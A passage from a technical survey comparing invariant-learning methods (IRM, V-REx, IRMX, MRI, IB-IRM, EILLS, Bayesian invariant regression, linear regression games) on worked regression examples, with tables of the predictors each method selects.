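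The experiment used the 2019 regression with three separate variances. It fixed the variance of X1 at 1 and that of the label noise at 2, and drew the variance of the noise in X2 at random for each of 1,000 environments. As the quantile approached 1, the fitted weights on X1 and X2 approached 1 and 0. The same equations also give the results when other variances change. In the table, any variance that stays fixed is set to 1 for X1, 2 for the label noise and 1 for the noise in X2.

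| What changes | Equal risk requires | Equal risk selects | Linear-head IRM selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in X2 | w2 = 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Variance of X1 | w1 + w2 = 1 | (0.333, 0.667) | (0.333, 0.667) |
| Label noise | w2 = 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Variance of X1 and label noise, together | w1 + w2 = 1 and w2 = 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Label noise and noise in X2, independently | w2 = 1 and w2 = 0 | Nothing | (1, 0) |

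In the second row, the regression of Y on both features is the same in every environment, so using X2 does no harm as long as only the variance of X1 changes. The last three rows involve label noise, and equal risk fails in each of them.

On Colored MNIST, where the rate of label noise is fixed, V-REx does about as well as IRM. Eastwood and colleagues report a test accuracy of 71.6% for V-REx and 69.7% for IRM when training starts from an ERM solution, compared with 72.1% for a network trained on grey digits. When training starts from random weights, V-REx drops to 55.2% and IRM to 52.5%. Across five image benchmarks, V-REx averaged 61.9%, IRM 61.6% and ERM 63.3%.

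### Equal risk combined with the IRM constraint

Chen and colleagues proposed IRMX, which imposes both conditions at once. In the standardised family, the extra solutions have w1 = 1/(2a) and a non-zero w2, so they violate the equal-risk condition. The zero predictor and the stable-feature predictor satisfy both conditions, and IRMX selects the stable-feature predictor because it has the lower loss.

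According to their proposition, the combined constraints in the two-bit problem admit exactly the predictors that unrestricted IRM admits, for every α. This is true for odd predictors. If predictors need not be odd, the constraints also admit others, such as 0.4·X1 + 0.4 when a = 0.8, but the stable-feature predictor has a lower loss than any of them.

Equal risk alone selects the stable-feature predictor in this family, but the regression with changing slopes shows why one would keep the IRM constraint. With two training slopes, 1 and 2, equal risk alone selects (0.344, 0.590), which has a loss of 0.344 in both training environments but 3.48 at a slope of −1. IRM alone selects one of its two extra solutions. When both conditions are imposed, equal risk excludes the extra solutions because their losses differ between the training environments, and IRM excludes (0.344, 0.590) because it fails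 the scalar test. Only the zero predictor and (1, 0) remain, and the combination selects (1, 0), the right predictor.

In the 2019 regression, no predictor satisfies both conditions, because the scalar test leaves only the zero predictor and f = X1, and both have losses that change with σ². If we replace the exact constraints with penalties, with weight λ on the IRMv1 penalty and μ on the variance of the losses, f = X1 has a lower objective than f = X2 only if λ is greater than about 7 + 3.1μ. In most of their experiments, Chen and colleagues gave V-REx a hundred times the preference of IRMv1. Their optimiser uses these preferences to choose a trade-off, not as fixed weights, but here that emphasis on V-REx would favour X2.

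A lemma in the same paper shows that, under squared loss, a predictor that unrestricted IRM admits also has equal risk across environments if E_e[Y²] and the distribution of the representation are the same in every environment. The two-bit problem meets these conditions, but the 2019 regression does not, because the variances of Y and X1 both double between environments.

### Equal covariance with the label

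Huh and Baidya call their replacement MRI. Its full version requires the average prediction given the label, E_e[f | Y], to be the same in every environment. The trainable version, MRI-v1, requires only that E_e[fY] be the same.

In the standardised family, E_e[fY] = a·w1 + b_e·w2. If this must be equal in two environments with different values of b_e, then w2 = 0, and minimising the loss gives w1 = a. The constrained problem has a single minimum because the constraint is the straight line w2 = 0. In a regression on angles, gradient descent with MRI-v1 reached the stable-feature predictor from every starting point tested, whereas IRMv1 usually did not.

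The argument extends to more features. Suppose the inputs are an invertible linear mixture of stable features and d_s spurious ones, and the predictor is linear. Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes every spurious feature if there are more than d_s training environments and the vectors E_e[spurious features × Y] are in general linear position. The constraint gives one linear equation in the spurious weights for each environment after the first, so d_s + 1 environments give enough equations. Unlike the corresponding result for IRM by Rosenfeld and colleagues, the theorem does not assume Gaussian features or a binary label.

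The proof also requires E_e[stable features × Y] to be the same in every environment. Huh and Baidya acknowledge that MRI requires the distributions of the label and the stable features to be fixed, which is more restrictive than what unrestricted IRM requires.

The 2019 regression violates this requirement. There E_e[X1·Y] = σ² and E_e[X2·Y] = 2σ², so

E_e[fY] = σ²·(w1 + 2w2)

This is equal in both environments only if w1 = −2w2. Every such predictor has zero covariance with the label, so non-zero weights only increase the loss, and MRI-v1 selects the zero predictor. Its losses are 10 and 20, twice those of f = X1.

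If we divided each variable by its standard deviation within each environment, this regression would become a standardised problem with a² = ½. Equal risk and MRI-v1 would then select a predictor equivalent to X1 in the original units. This works because the variances of X1 and the label noise double together. It would not work if only the label noise changed, since a would then differ between environments. The same rescaling can create extra solutions for IRM, as it does in the regression with changing slopes if there are at least three slopes and the label noise has a variance of 0.5 instead of 2.

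On images, where the label distribution was fixed, MRI-v1 did well. The table gives test risks for the networks of the previous section.

| Task | Oracle | IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | MRI-v1, penalty method | MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angles, regression | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Angles, classification | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Colored MNIST, original | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
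| Colored MNIST, reliable digit | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

MRI-v1 never produced the zero predictor, even with the penalty method, which led IRMv1 to produce it on all four tasks. The advantage of MRI-v1 is mostly lower risk. With the augmented Lagrangian method, its test accuracy on the two versions of Colored MNIST was 65% and 90%, compared with 66% and 91% for IRMv1. On the two photographic benchmarks, it had lower test risk than ERM but was less accurate, at 71% against 75% on one and 36% against 39% on the other.

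### An information bottleneck

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) keeps the IRM constraint but changes how to choose among feasible predictors. Its method, IB-IRM, picks the predictor with the lowest output entropy among the feasible predictors whose average loss is below a threshold. Entropy measures how much information the output carries, so minimizing it is meant to discard whatever the prediction does not need.

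The information bottleneck addresses a different problem, in which the stable feature determines the label completely. Suppose the label equals a stable bit and usually agrees with a spurious bit. Every linear classifier that gives the stable bit the larger weight then classifies the training data perfectly, and IRM's objective does not favor the one that ignores the spurious bit. That classifier's representation has lower entropy, so the bottleneck selects it. In the cows-and-camels problem from the 2021 unit tests, adding the bottleneck reduced IRM's error rate from 45% to zero with three environments. With six environments, the error rate was still 43% with the bottleneck.

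According to the theorem, IB-IRM keeps IRM's guarantee for linear regression. The guarantee requires more than 2d training environments in general position, where d is the number of inputs, and a threshold on the squared error that is above the variance of the label noise and no higher than the variance of the label. If the threshold equals the variance of the label, the zero predictor also meets it, so the threshold has to be lower unless something else excludes that predictor.

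The standardised family is not in general position, and there the new criterion causes trouble. For Gaussian variables, entropy rises with variance, and the trainable version of IB-IRM penalises the variance of the output directly. But a feasible predictor's average squared error is the variance of Y minus the average variance of f, so the one with the lowest variance has the highest loss:

| Feasible predictor | Average squared error | Average variance |
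|---|---|---|
| Extra solution, positive | 0.318 | 0.682 |
| Stable-feature predictor | 0.360 | 0.640 |
| Extra solution, negative | 0.682 | 0.318 |
| Zero predictor | 1.000 | 0 |

With a threshold between 0.360 and 0.682, minimising the variance selects the stable-feature predictor. Between 0.682 and 1, it selects the negative extra solution, although the theorem allows these thresholds. Choosing a threshold in the right range requires knowing roughly how well X1 alone predicts the label, which the method is supposed to determine.

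The penalised version replaces the threshold with a term γ·Var(f) added to the half-squared loss, so the objective for a feasible predictor is ½ − (½ − γ)·Var(f). It selects the same predictor as IRM when γ is below ½ and the zero predictor when γ is above ½. No value of γ selects the stable-feature predictor in this example. In the 2019 regression, the only feasible predictors are f = X1 and the zero predictor, so the penalised version works if γ is below ½. The original version works there with any threshold between 15 and 30.

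Using variance instead of entropy matters in the two-bit problem. The stable-feature predictor takes two values with equal probability, so its entropy is 1 bit, while each extra solution takes four values and has more than 1.8 bits. Minimising entropy would therefore select the stable-feature predictor over both extra solutions, for any threshold between 0.360 and 1. With Gaussian features, entropy and variance give the same ranking, so switching to entropy would not remove the difficulty.

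The published regression results show no benefit from the bottleneck. In the larger version of the 2019 regression, IB-IRM had an average squared error of 11.7 with three environments, compared with 11.2 for IRM and 10.4 for the oracle. Huh and Baidya tested IB-IRM on their angle classification task with 50 random hyperparameter settings and found that it did much worse than MRI-v1.

### Richer heads and calibration

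Kamath and colleagues recommended richer heads, and Wald and colleagues trained for calibration in every environment. The two approaches impose the same constraint when the head is fully flexible. That constraint removes the extra solutions in the two-bit problem but not in the Gaussian version.

Letting the head add a multiple of f³ gives a second equation, E_e[f³·(Y − f)] = 0, which excludes the positive extra solution on two bits but not the extra solution with Gaussian features. On two bits, the left-hand side is −0.006 at β = 0.2 and −0.015 at β = 0.25. With Gaussian features, E_e[f⁴] = 3·E_e[f²]² and E_e[f³·Y] = 3·E_e[f²]·E_e[fY], so the new equation reduces to the scalar test, which the extra solution already passes. Higher powers don't exclude it either, because the mean of Y given f is exactly f.

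On the 2019 regression, richer heads change nothing among linear predictors, and the constraint still selects f = X1.

### A fixed distribution of the label given the prediction

A stronger condition requires the whole distribution of Y given f to be the same in every environment. This excludes the extra solutions in both versions of the standardised family, because the mean of Y given f differs between environments in the two-bit version and the variance of Y given f differs in the Gaussian version.

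For Gaussian features, this condition is closely related to IRMX. A calibrated predictor's loss is half the conditional variance of the label, so requiring equal risk is the same as requiring equal conditional variance. Equal risk and the scalar test together therefore fix the entire conditional distribution.

The drawback is also the same. In the 2019 regression, no linear predictor satisfies the condition. The predictor f = X1 fails because the label noise doubles. If w2 is not zero, the slope of Y on f changes with σ², unless f is uncorrelated with Y, in which case the conditional variance doubles. Even the zero predictor fails, because the variance of Y changes. A method that enforces this condition exactly returns no predictor on any problem where the amount of label noise varies, even though the best prediction from X1 is the same in every environment.

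### Selecting subsets of inputs

Statisticians have mostly kept to the older approach of choosing a subset of the inputs. This prevents the extra solutions because the method cannot combine X1 and X2 into a single number before testing it.

Invariant causal prediction returns only the inputs that appear in every passing subset. In the 2019 regression no subset passes, so it returns nothing. In the standardised family, the subset {X1} passes, but so does the empty subset, because the distribution of Y is the same in every environment. These two subsets have no input in common, so the procedure again returns nothing. It would succeed on the standardised family if it returned the passing subset that predicts best.

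Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, describe EILLS, a method by Fan and colleagues that looks for invariant conditional means instead, by penalising correlations between the inputs and the regression errors. An exact version requires the prediction error to be uncorrelated with each chosen input in every environment. In both of our two-input problems, only the zero predictor and the stable-feature predictor satisfy this constraint, and the stable-feature predictor has the lower loss. The constraint works in the 2019 regression because it does not depend on the variance of the error, and in the standardised family because it tests each input separately. But EILLS still has to search over subsets of the inputs, so the objections that Arjovsky and colleagues raised against invariant causal prediction on images apply to it too.

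Zhang and colleagues' own method treats each input as having one of two roles. A stable input has a single coefficient in the equation for the label, shared by all environments:

Y = Σ β_j·X_j + noise, with the same noise variance in every environment

A spurious input instead responds to the label, with its own coefficient in each environment:

X_j = α_j,e·Y + noise

The prior makes these roles exclusive, so the data have to favour one or the other for each input. A model that gave every X_j a shared coefficient would tend to include spurious inputs. Zhang and colleagues prove that ordinary Bayesian selection on the pooled data includes them unless their effects cancel across environments.

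Their main theorem is that the posterior probability of the true set of stable inputs approaches 1 as the total sample grows. This holds if no environment has a negligible share of the data, the coefficients are not too small, a spurious input depends more strongly on the label than on the stable inputs, and the environments differ enough to identify the set. The method may keep inputs that are unrelated to the label, and a second selection step is needed to remove them.

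In simulations with ten inputs, the method recovered the true set more often than EILLS, invariant causal prediction and an earlier Bayesian method. Adding an environment with reversed spurious effects helped more than adding data of the same kind. Three environments of 25 examples, one reversed, gave a larger improvement than two identical environments of 50.

The standardised Gaussian family does not meet the published identification conditions, because the distribution of X1 never changes. A model in which X1 causes Y then fits the data as well as one in which X1 responds to Y. But the causal model needs only one coefficient for X1, while the other needs one per environment, so with enough data the posterior should favour the simpler causal model and classify X1 as stable. It should classify X2 as spurious, since no shared coefficient fits both environments.

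The 2019 regression violates the assumption of a fixed noise variance. Given X2, the label's variance and regression weight are both 0.952 in one environment and 0.976 in the other, so a shared equation fits both environments almost perfectly. Given X1, the weight is fixed but the variance doubles. The model that treats X2 as the stable input has a higher log-likelihood by about 0.027 per example, or 27 for a thousand examples, so the posterior should concentrate on the spurious feature, the same result as for equal risk.

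### Linear regression games

*Linear Regression Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar, 2020) avoids both the subset search and IRM's non-convex penalty. Each of two environments is a player that chooses a weight vector, and the predictor is the sum of the two vectors. Each player minimises the predictor's loss in its own environment. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can lower its loss by changing only its own vector.

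Without limits on the weights, an equilibrium exists only if both environments have the same least-squares solution. Otherwise each player keeps undoing the other's move. The method therefore restricts every weight to lie between −W and W, which guarantees an equilibrium. If the least-squares weight on X2 differs between the two environments, one player's weight reaches its limit and the other player determines the sum.

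The main theorem assumes that inputs have mean zero, that W is large enough to allow each least-squares solution, and that any input whose least-squares weight changes is uncorrelated with all the other inputs. The equilibrium weight on each input is then:

- zero, if its two least-squares weights have opposite signs
- the least-squares weight closer to zero, if they have the same sign

If each player repeatedly minimises its own loss, the process converges to this equilibrium, and each step is a least-squares problem with bounds on the weights. Ahuja and colleagues also prove that, for a class of models where a hidden variable influences both the label and the spurious inputs, the equilibrium is closer to the stable-feature predictor than ERM's solution, except in rare cases.

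Both of our problems have correlated inputs, so the theorem does not apply, but we can solve for the equilibrium directly. In the main standardised example, the equilibrium is (0.693, 0.223), only a little better than ERM's solution of (0.692, 0.246). If b_e has opposite signs in the two environments, the players cancel each other's weight on X2 and the equilibrium is exactly (a, 0). In the 2019 regression, the equilibrium is (0.091, 0.909), which is the least-squares solution for σ² = 10.

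The game's result looks much better in the published two-input experiment, where it gave (0.95, 0.05), compared with (0.34, 0.67) for ERM and (0.63, 0.44) for IRM. The label noise there had a variance of 0.04 in one environment and 4 in the other. At a variance of 0.04, X1 is almost a copy of the label and the least-squares weight on X2 is close to zero, and the game uses that environment's weight. Its success therefore depends on an environment where the spurious feature is nearly useless or has the opposite sign, and neither condition holds in two environments with σ² = 10 and 20.

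### What each method selects

The table gives weights (w1, w2) for linear predictors. Where the two-bit and Gaussian versions of the standardised example differ, it lists both.

| Method | Standardised example | 2019 regression |
|---|---|---|
| Stable-feature predictor (the right answer) | (0.8, 0) | (1, 0) |
| ERM | (0.692, 0.246) | (0.0625, 0.9375) |
| Linear-head IRM | (0.625, 0.331) | (1, 0) |
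| Equal risk (V-REx) | (0.8, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Equal risk and linear-head IRM (IRMX) | (0.8, 0) | No predictor qualifies |
| Equal E_e[fY] (MRI-v1) | (0.8, 0) | (0, 0) |
| IB-IRM with a variance penalty | (0.625, 0.331) if γ < ½, (0, 0) if γ > ½ | (1, 0) if γ < ½, (0, 0) if γ > ½ |
| Unrestricted head, or calibration | Bits: (0.8, 0). Gaussian: (0.625, 0.331) | (1, 0) |
| Fixed distribution of Y given f | (0.8, 0) | No predictor qualifies |
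| Invariant causal prediction | No inputs | No inputs |
| Error uncorrelated with each chosen input (exact EILLS) | (0.8, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Bayesian environment-invariant regression (Gaussian, large samples) | X1 | X2 |
| Linear regression game | (0.693, 0.223) | (0.091, 0.909) |
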